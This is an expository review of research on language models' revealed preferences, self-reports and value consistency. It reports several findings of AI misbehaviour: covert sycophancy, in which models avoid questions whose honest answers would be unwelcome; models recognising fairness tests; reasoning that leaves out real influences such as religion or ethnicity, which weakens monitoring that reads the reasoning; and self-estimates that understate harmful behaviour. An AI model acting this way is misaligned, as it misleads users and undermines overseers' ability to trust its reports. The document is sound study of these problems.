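Wang and colleagues gave 20 models choices between tasks and required them to do whatever they picked. In the first experiment, each model chose between a list of items and another twice as long. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices. Wang and colleagues compared how often it chose the shorter list at the same length of output, so that a general dislike of long answers would not count as a dislike of tedium.

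Models usually took the shorter list more often when the task was tedious. The difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason (a correlation of 0.83), and less clearly among nine that don't (0.58, not significant). Tedium may not be the cause, because all three tedious tasks have right answers. Each extra item is therefore another chance to make a mistake, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Creative tasks with strict rules, such as verses with a fixed number of syllables, would help separate the two explanations.

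In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added a tenth category of 20 questions that a language model had written to elicit the kind of essay models produce when free to write about anything. Nearly every model preferred the tenth category to the others. But it was also the only category written by a language model, so the models may have responded to its style, although the researchers had tried to imitate Quora's.

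They then labelled a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features, including how likely it was that an honest answer would be unwelcome. A "high" label on that feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points on average. The chance of choosing such a question over one at the reference level, with the other features equal and no position effect, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{310/400}} \approx 0.14$$

So models would choose the question with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. They would choose obscene questions, which scored −463 points, only about 6.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths *covert sycophancy* because the model, instead of flattering the user, avoids questions where an honest answer would disappoint.

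The 14% is less secure than a conjoint estimate because nobody randomised the features. Questions with unwelcome answers may also be harder or more personal, and the analysis can adjust only for the features it includes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that properties correlated with their labels could explain the result. The labels are also uncertain, since each model did its own labelling and the models agreed only moderately. A stronger test would keep the question the same and randomise the facts, for example by asking whether a business plan is sound and attaching accounts that are either healthy or very poor. A model that avoids a question when it has an alternative would not necessarily answer that question dishonestly if it had no alternative.

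The third experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments. Models had to begin the task they chose, and the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without having warned them. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate.

The design compared each question or work task only with those of the same number in other categories, so the 200 Quora questions formed 20 groups with no comparisons between them. Category averages are still meaningful because every group contains one question from each category, but the results can't support a ranking of all 200 questions. Such a ranking would require a chain of comparisons connecting all the options.

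Having to do the task also may not have changed any of the choices. A person who must sort 160 words loses time, but nobody knows whether a model loses anything comparable. Wang and colleagues avoid the question by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. They could have tested whether the requirement mattered by presenting the same pairs without requiring the work and comparing the choices.

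### Auditing models for bias

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models favour or penalise applicants by race in hiring, lending and medical triage, and whether the answer depends on the format. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran had five models rate applications from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applicants, using names to signal race and sex. The rankings allowed ties, so they were not forced choices.

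None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The largest demographic effect in the hiring rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, while the effect of being listed first was 0.094. The difference between the two was not statistically reliable, so the results don't establish that position mattered more than race. The results still show that an audit that always listed one group first could produce an apparent bias as large as any it was meant to detect.

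The models ranked the four applications equal every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. The ties on names may therefore not be an attempt to hide a bias, although the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases when asked about its purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a forced ranking of identical applications would mostly reflect the order in which they were presented.

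Once the applications also differed in quality, the ties disappeared. When asked an open question about the request, the models said it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. When the question was multiple-choice, they picked that answer for 70% of these rankings, but also for 74% of rankings with no demographic difference, so they evidently got the idea from the list of answers. Researchers who want to know whether a model has recognised a test should therefore ask an open question.

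Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to find out how small a bias they could detect. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The confidence interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so an audit of that size could easily miss it. In hiring, they added 12,000 ranked applicants and could then rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. They had no comparable precision for lending or triage.

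## Comparing a model's account of its choices with the choices

Researchers can ask a model which attribute decided a choice, or how much each attribute counted, and compare the answer with attribute weights estimated from its choices. Nisbett and Bellows made much the same comparison with people in the 1970s. With a language model, researchers can also train the model to use known attribute weights, look for the computation that produced its report, and ask a different model the same question.

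### Naming the decisive attribute

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models, each with and without reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Every option had four attributes at a low, medium or high level, and each option in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to reply in one line with its choice and the attribute that mattered most, such as "B. Safety."

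For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logit with a position term to the choices from 400 pairs and then applied it to 100 new pairs. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1. If β<sub>k</sub> is the weight on attribute *k* and *d*<sub>k</sub> is option A's level minus option B's, the attribute's contribution to the choice is

$$C_k = \beta_k\,d_k$$

A positive contribution favours A and a negative one favours B. The fitted *driver* is the attribute that contributes most to the option the logit predicts. Here is one pair with invented weights:

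| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | high | medium | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.8 | low | high | −2 | −1.6 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | low | medium | −1 | −0.3 |
| Durability | 0.5 | medium | medium | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.7, so without position bias the model would choose drug A with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.7</sup>), or 33%. The logit therefore predicts B. Safety is the driver, even though efficacy has the largest weight, because the drugs differ more on safety. An answer of "B. Safety" counts as a match, but "B. Adherence" does not.

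The logit predicted 80.4% of the choices in the new pairs, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

The baseline should be higher than the 25% expected from picking one of the four attributes at random, because even a model with no information about its weights can limit its guess to the attributes that favour the option it has just picked. In the example, only safety and adherence favour drug B, so a random choice between them would match the driver half the time. In many other pairs, only one attribute favours the chosen option. If the levels are equally common and the weights moderately unequal, guessing this way would match the driver in roughly 50% of all cases.

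The highest achievable score is also well below 100%, because the logit sometimes predicts the wrong choice. Suppose it predicts drug B, but the model picks drug A and names efficacy, which favours A. The logit's driver favours B, so the answer counts as a mismatch whatever the model's reason was. A model that always names an attribute in favour of its own choice can therefore match in at most 80.4% of cases. The observed 61% is a little over a third of the way from informed guessing to that limit.

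In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also had each model score how decisive every attribute difference was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, so naming the attribute along with the choice gave no measurable advantage. However, the separate scoring was an easier test, because the models did not have to justify choices that the logit had failed to predict.

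The driver is an estimate that depends on the logit's assumptions of additive weights and equal steps between levels. Freedman and Toni relaxed these assumptions in two other statistical models, which gave the same driver as the logit in about 96% and 93% of cases. The form of the statistical model therefore explains few of the mismatches. But all three estimate average tendencies, and the model being studied may not weigh the attributes the same way each time. When Freedman and Toni repeated a pair or changed its layout, two answers gave the same choice only 73% of the time.

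Some mismatches also occur because two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model actually chose. Part of the difference is automatic, because the gap tends to be wide when only one attribute favours the chosen option, which leaves only one sensible attribute to name.

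Changing the options gives the best evidence that the driver is more than a product of fitting the logit. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the driver, Freedman and Toni set both options to "medium" on one of the two attributes. This changed the choice in 59.6% of cases when they did it to the driver and 30.6% when they did it to the named attribute. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because repeated answers sometimes differ. When the two attributes differ, the logit is usually a better guide than the model's account to what would change the choice.

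However, the models did not name attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

### Training known weights into a model

In a study like Freedman and Toni's, a mismatch between a model's report and the estimated drivers of its choices could come from an inaccurate report or a bad estimate. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reduced this problem by choosing how much each attribute would count. They invented 100 buyers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. For each buyer, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for the five attributes of the options. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each buyer, leaving the weights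 out of the training data.

The researchers next had the models make 50 new choices for each buyer and used a logit to estimate the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked and the logit could recover the weights it had taught. Finally, the researchers asked each model ten times per buyer, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers.

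The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the same models without the training correlated with these estimated weights at 0.10 and −0.01.

This is a stronger test than asking about preferences a model already has. Most people want a quiet flat with high ceilings, so a model could describe its ordinary preferences correctly by describing what most people want. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess his preference from common sense, as the untrained models' near-zero correlations confirm. A model also could not infer the weights from its earlier choices, because those were in other conversations.

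The reports were still far from precise. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. The true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, since 50 choices leave some error in the estimates. But correlation ignores errors of scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would have a correlation of 1.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half the buyers. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new buyers whose weights the models had not been trained on, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This result is harder to interpret because the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a buyer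 such as Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. They may have become better at reporting their weights, or only better at expressing common-sense assumptions on a scale from −100 to 100.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people. The comparison is loose because the people had ordinary preferences and no training in reporting them, whereas the models were imitating characters.

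The researchers do not claim that the models inspected their own decision process. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to avoid flats with high ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who dislikes them. The description would be accurate even if it neither influenced the choices nor depended on whatever produced them.

### Where an accurate report comes from

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and uses "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded. If something later changes the model's choices, a grounded report should change with them, while a separately learned description could stay the same and become false.

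They repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose internal workings are open to inspection. Instead of retraining a whole model, they trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to it. Models of every size learned to choose as the buyers would, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the weights accurately. It learned to do so late:

| Training steps | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
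|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. Between the two points, the model's choices improved only modestly, but its reports went from poor to good, even though nobody trained it on reports. A model can therefore follow a preference reliably for some time before it can describe that preference.

Language models process text through a stack of layers, and this one has 64. By removing parts of the adapter, Atkinson and colleagues found that the information about preferences lay five or six layers closer to the start of the stack in the later version. They suspect that the model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough in the stack. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, which forced it to store what it learned there. The smaller model's reports became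 markedly more accurate.

They then looked for a sign of grounding that does not require reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new buyer, with one model built on the early version of the large model and the other on the late version. All 64 chose well, but only those built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

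Similarity scores of this kind only approximate cause and effect, so the researchers also tested it directly by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that effect.

This is good evidence that choosing and reporting can draw on the same learned information, but it doesn't yet provide a test for a single model. The accurate models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one in six accurate models would score below the average inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer through an unrelated process. Also, every accurate model came from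 the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so some of the difference in scores could come from the extra training rather than from accuracy.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The researchers in these experiments asked about attributes they had already listed. Models that write out their reasoning also give an unprompted account, which can omit something important. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such omissions.

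A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might influence a decision, such as religion or the formality of the writing. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The model under test then accepts or rejects each version and explains why. The feature's effect on the decision has the same form as an AMCE, although the model does not have to choose between two applicants.

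The search reports a feature if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other, after a Bonferroni correction, and the model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unmentioned effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points:

| Task | Unmentioned influence | Model | Change in acceptance |
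|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 points |
| Admissions | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | +6.0 points |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Loans | Female applicant | GPT-4.1 | +1.7 points |

All the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. An earlier study of the same hiring data found effects about twice as large when models answered without reasoning first.

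In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. The explanation for the rejection was that his debts were too high for his income, and the explanation for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither mentioned religion. A single pair proves little, since the model might have changed its decision on rereading an identical application. Stronger evidence comes from 2,500 applications, where membership of a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 points.

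Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed, but chance could have caused some of those changes. The reported effect and significance level imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 applications, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against. If religion only ever helped, and chance produced equal numbers of changes in both directions, religion caused about 90 of the 350. A model that cited religion in exactly those 90 cases would cite it in only about 26% of the changed cases. Because this is below the 30% threshold, religion would still count as an unmentioned influence. The 12.4% is well below 26%, so omissions remain likely in this example, but the threshold by itself doesn't establish them.

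The search can also miss false accounts, because Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. A model that called ethnicity irrelevant while favouring minority applicants would therefore escape detection. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features far more often than the other models, including one race-related feature that appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its answers sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan.

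Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search on Gemma 3 27B by instructing the model to favour or penalise certain features, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. The cause of an effect is harder to establish with natural biases, because a rewritten application can differ in more than the intended feature. An automated check for this problem removed 42% of the proposed features, but the researchers acknowledge that some flawed ones may have passed.

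An omission doesn't show that a model concealed anything. A 3-point effect changes few decisions, and the computation that produces the written reasoning may have no access to it. The finding still matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI systems

A model can report its own preferences accurately by drawing on what it knows about models in general. If most models put efficacy first when they choose drugs, a model that has learned this will often name the right attribute. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from this general knowledge.

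They studied how models behave under different conditions, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each of many school subjects. Each model predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with its measured behaviour. They used nine evaluations and nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. These are the average correlations:

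| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

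Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.35 overstates how well other models' answers predict the behaviour of the model under test, because averaging several answers removes some of their noise. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

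In some evaluations, models behave too similarly for self-knowledge to show. In a test of capability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models, which left them hardly anything to predict from self-knowledge. But in one test of whether agents follow company policy, the share was about 97%, and the models' predictions about themselves were still weak. After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's own predictions, made with the test questions in view, had a correlation of 0.12 with the remaining variation (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). They warn that this small positive result could come from a careful reading of the questions rather than from self-knowledge.

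When a high rate would be harmful, models gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference averaged 15 percentage points when they estimated from a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. The bias has the same direction as social desirability bias, though the experiment can't show whether it has a similar cause.

This objection applies to Freedman and Toni's 61%, since a different model shown the same pair and choice might name the driver just as often. It also applies to the reports that Plunkett and colleagues collected about preferences they had not trained. It does not apply to the reports about random weights, because a model could not work out the weight Macbeth gives to ceiling height from general facts about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar also studied rates of behaviour, not attribute weights, and a model might report more accurately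 on how it weighs features it can see than on how often it gives in to pressure.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related objection about the prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that a report shows *privileged access* only if it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. In an earlier study, researchers gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and used the models' internal states to measure how strongly their own knowledge competed with each statement. The models then predicted which of three classes the measurement fell into, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome". These were right 48% to 57% of the time and matched or beat the models in every comparison, so the models' accuracy didn't require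 access to their internal states.

Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for cues in the prompt, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens. They also set a stricter condition, that a model must form a representation of its own internal state. Accurate reports can't establish this, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold could be right every time without forming such a representation. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found between choosing and reporting is evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show that a model meets this stricter condition.

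The stricter condition matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether a report is reliable. In the hiring study, the researcher could ask the model for its eight attribute weights, then ask other models to guess them from the same applications. Only the accuracy of the model's own report beyond that of the other models' guesses would count as self-knowledge. The report on parenthood needs a separate check, because many models would probably claim to give it no weight. A model could be wrong about parenthood, the attribute the study is meant to test, and still achieve a high overall correlation by describing the other seven weights well.

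## When a language model's general values and its choices disagree

A recruiter might accurately report how much experience and parenthood count in a hiring decision, yet be wrong about their more general values, such as whether they care more about fairness or efficiency. Researchers look for this mismatch in language models by asking about general values and then presenting concrete cases where those values conflict.

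### One principle at a time

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and matched each with several concrete scenarios. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered yes. In a matching scenario, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when the car would then hit one other person, but not when it would hit two.

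Gu and colleagues put each general question in ten different wordings and recorded how often the model favoured a principle *P*. They then compared this share with the share in the scenarios:

$$D = \left|\Pr(P \mid \text{scenario}) - \Pr(P)\right|$$

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this could be chance, because *D* can't be negative. With ten questions of each kind, a model that favoured a principle half the time in both settings would still have an average deviation of about 0.18.

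Some of the deviations are not contradictions either. A model that accepts one death to save five can consistently refuse to accept two. Another general question was whether "people" put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the scenarios the model had to choose as Peter or Kate. As Peter, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner, and as Kate the one with the higher income. This suggests a stereotype about men and women. However, the general question was about people and the scenarios had the model imitate a person, so neither measured the model's own preference.

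Wang and colleagues object that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences, because the model had no reason to think it was really controlling a car. Its preferences can be inferred from its choices in the scenarios, but those choices have no consequences. The same is true of most research on the gap between a model's general values and its choices. Such comparisons can still show whether a model's general answers predict its answers in particular cases, but even a perfect match would not establish what the model does when its choices have consequences.

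### Correlating two rankings

Researchers can cover many values by ranking them twice. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the first ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions about which of two values was more important, presenting every pair in both orders and five wordings.

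The second ranking came from 3,000 invented dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system discovers that another has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each action. If the model under test reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Each value's Elo score comes from its wins and losses across all the dilemmas.

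The usual measure of agreement between the two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the direct questions and first in the dilemmas. That difference of 13 places adds 169 to the sum of squared differences, which alone lowers the correlation by 0.25.

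The correlation between the ranking from direct answers and the ranking from dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Unrelated rankings of 16 values would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The direct answers barely predicted the dilemma ranking, but the dilemma ranking was not the reverse of the direct one. Adding definitions of the values to the direct questions hardly changed the resulting ranking, so the models probably did not misunderstand the words.

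Nobody randomised the values in the dilemmas, just as nobody randomised the features of Wang and colleagues' questions. If the action that protects privacy is usually also the more cautious one, the analysis will attribute to privacy choices that the model made out of caution. The direct questions, meanwhile, don't specify how much of each value is at stake. A person can rank truthfulness above privacy and still refuse to publish a medical record to correct a trivial error.

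### The same gap in people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same two tests, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. In the first, a standard questionnaire, respondents rated how much each of 40 short portraits resembled them. The second used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two language models wrote an action for each value in each situation, and respondents chose among four actions at a time. In one request, a parent is upset that an ex-partner will introduce their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle.

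The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the choices was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 Americans, so general values matched choices only weakly in both groups. These figures are too imprecise to show that people are more consistent than models, since a correlation of 0.32 over ten values has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79.

People and models agreed with each other far more than either group's choices agreed with its questionnaire answers. The average person's scores correlated with the average model's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the choices. This may be because some values led to better advice than others. For example, insisting on your rights as a parent may be a poor way to settle a dispute, even for someone who values power. If so, the choice scores partly measure the quality of the actions written for each value.

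*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also shows that the choice of measure matters. The match between people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI responses was near zero when the researchers measured attributes with features computed from the text, but positive when they used other participants' perceptions. Most of the text features corresponded only weakly to what people perceived, so they may have hidden a real relationship. Chiu and colleagues had people check the value labels for 150 of their dilemmas, with good results, but a correct label doesn't show that the value decided the choice.

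### What happens when "it depends" is allowed

The direct questions in Chiu and colleagues' study forced the model to pick a value, but some models give neutral answers even when the prompt requires a choice. Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their analysis because it did this on about 84% of the general questions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format matters. They used the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas with 24 models, sometimes adding two neutral options, "equal" and "depends". They left the neutral answers out of the rankings.

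| Direct questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the direct questions allowed a neutral answer, the models gave one between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The second row of the table therefore uses only the answers in which a model put one value first.

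This selection can raise the correlation even if the model's views stay the same. Each value is compared with 15 others. Suppose the model has a firm preference in five of each value's comparisons and no real preference in the other ten. Privacy wins all five of its firm comparisons, and creativity loses all five of its own. If the model has to choose, it answers the other ten arbitrarily, so privacy wins about 67% of its comparisons and creativity about 33%, each with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the model can be neutral, those ten comparisons are excluded, and the win rates become 100% and 0%. The ranking then contains less noise, so it can match the dilemma ranking more closely.

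Noise alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise for Llama. Random noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the ranking's reliability, meaning the share of its variation that isn't noise. To reduce a correlation of 0.7 to 0.2, the reliability of the forced ranking could be at most

$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 0.08$$

At least 92% of the variation in the forced ranking would have to be noise. Chiu and colleagues found much better agreement than that between their five wordings, although they tested other models. With only 16 values, chance could account for some of the rise. The forced answers might also be wrong in a consistent way, for example if a model without a firm view always picks the nobler-sounding value.

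The wording may also have contributed. Mahajan and colleagues' four-option questions ask which value should take priority when two conflict, which is closer to a dilemma than some of Chiu and colleagues' questions, such as which value is more important "to you". If the forced condition kept the original wording, the two conditions differed in both wording and answer options.

So the 0.7 applies only to Llama's firmest priorities, not to all 16 values. The excluded answers are also informative, because a model that answers "depends" and then decides case by case is doing what it said it would. A forced question can make this look like a gap between the model's stated values and its choices, and excluding the answer hides the fact that they agree.

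The drop in the third row has a simpler cause, which is that some models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model is neutral in 95% of them, only 150 of the 3,000 choices remain to rank 16 values, and these are probably unusual cases, such as those where one action is plainly unacceptable. A correlation near zero then mostly reflects a poorly estimated ranking. Negative correlations can also arise by chance, since two unrelated rankings of 16 values have a correlation below −0.26 about one time in six.

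The format also affected whether more capable models had significantly more consistent rankings. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation was 0.58 (*p* = 0.02) when only the direct questions allowed neutrality, and it was not significant in the other two conditions. Researchers should report results for all three conditions, along with how often each model was neutral. Forced dilemmas are still appropriate for predicting what a system will do when it has to choose. For example, a monitor that finds manipulated results must either report them or not.

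Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent, and the match between ranking and choices often got worse, including for the Claude models. But the models had to classify which values supported each action, and their classifications may have differed from the labels the researchers used for scoring.

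### Predicting decisions under uncertainty

One way to choose between a reported and an inferred preference is to see which better predicts further decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to medical diagnosis. A model read about a patient, then diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability *p* that the patient had the disease.

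If *c*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, *c*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing the disease and *c*<sub>D</sub> the cost of deferring, the expected costs of the three actions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

Suppose a model assigns a loss of 1 to diagnosing a disease that is absent, 4 to missing one that is present, and 0.5 to deferring. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease, the expected losses are 0.95 for diagnosing it, 0.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should rule it out. If the loss for missing the disease were 20 instead of 4, ruling it out would have an expected loss of 1, and the model should defer even though the probability is the same.

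Yamin and colleagues fitted a random utility model to the decisions to infer the costs, and also asked each model to report its costs directly. They then calculated how often each set of costs predicted the model's actual decision:

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
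| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general made Llama's reported weighting of the two errors a better predictor of its decisions (60.4% correct) but made DeepSeek-R1's a worse one (32.4%).

The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they then used them to predict. Overfitting should be slight, since there are so few costs to estimate. A bigger concern is that several models deferred almost every time in some settings. Any sufficiently low cost of deferring would predict those decisions well, so we may learn little from a high score about how the model weighs the two kinds of error. It would help to compare each score with the success rate of always guessing the model's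 most common action.

In a stronger test, Yamin and colleagues told the models to use specified costs. They used the costs inferred earlier to predict how much the models' decisions would improve by that standard. Predicted and actual improvement correlated at 0.56. A similar prediction failed when they gave the models accurate probabilities instead (a correlation of −0.26), because this information also changed how the models traded off errors against deferral. Inferred costs can therefore predict behaviour beyond the original choices, but changing the prompt may change the costs.

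### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a person might. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or enacting different policies, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The fitted values predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so the preferences were highly coherent by this measure.

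The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared entries for outcomes in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries for outcomes in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome.

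Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Contrast | First version wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
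| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Urging the models to make an effort improved their essays in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were not already writing as well as they could, and the judges could detect better work. Neither larger differences in value between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before writing produced larger effects. Essays written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written with no stated prize.

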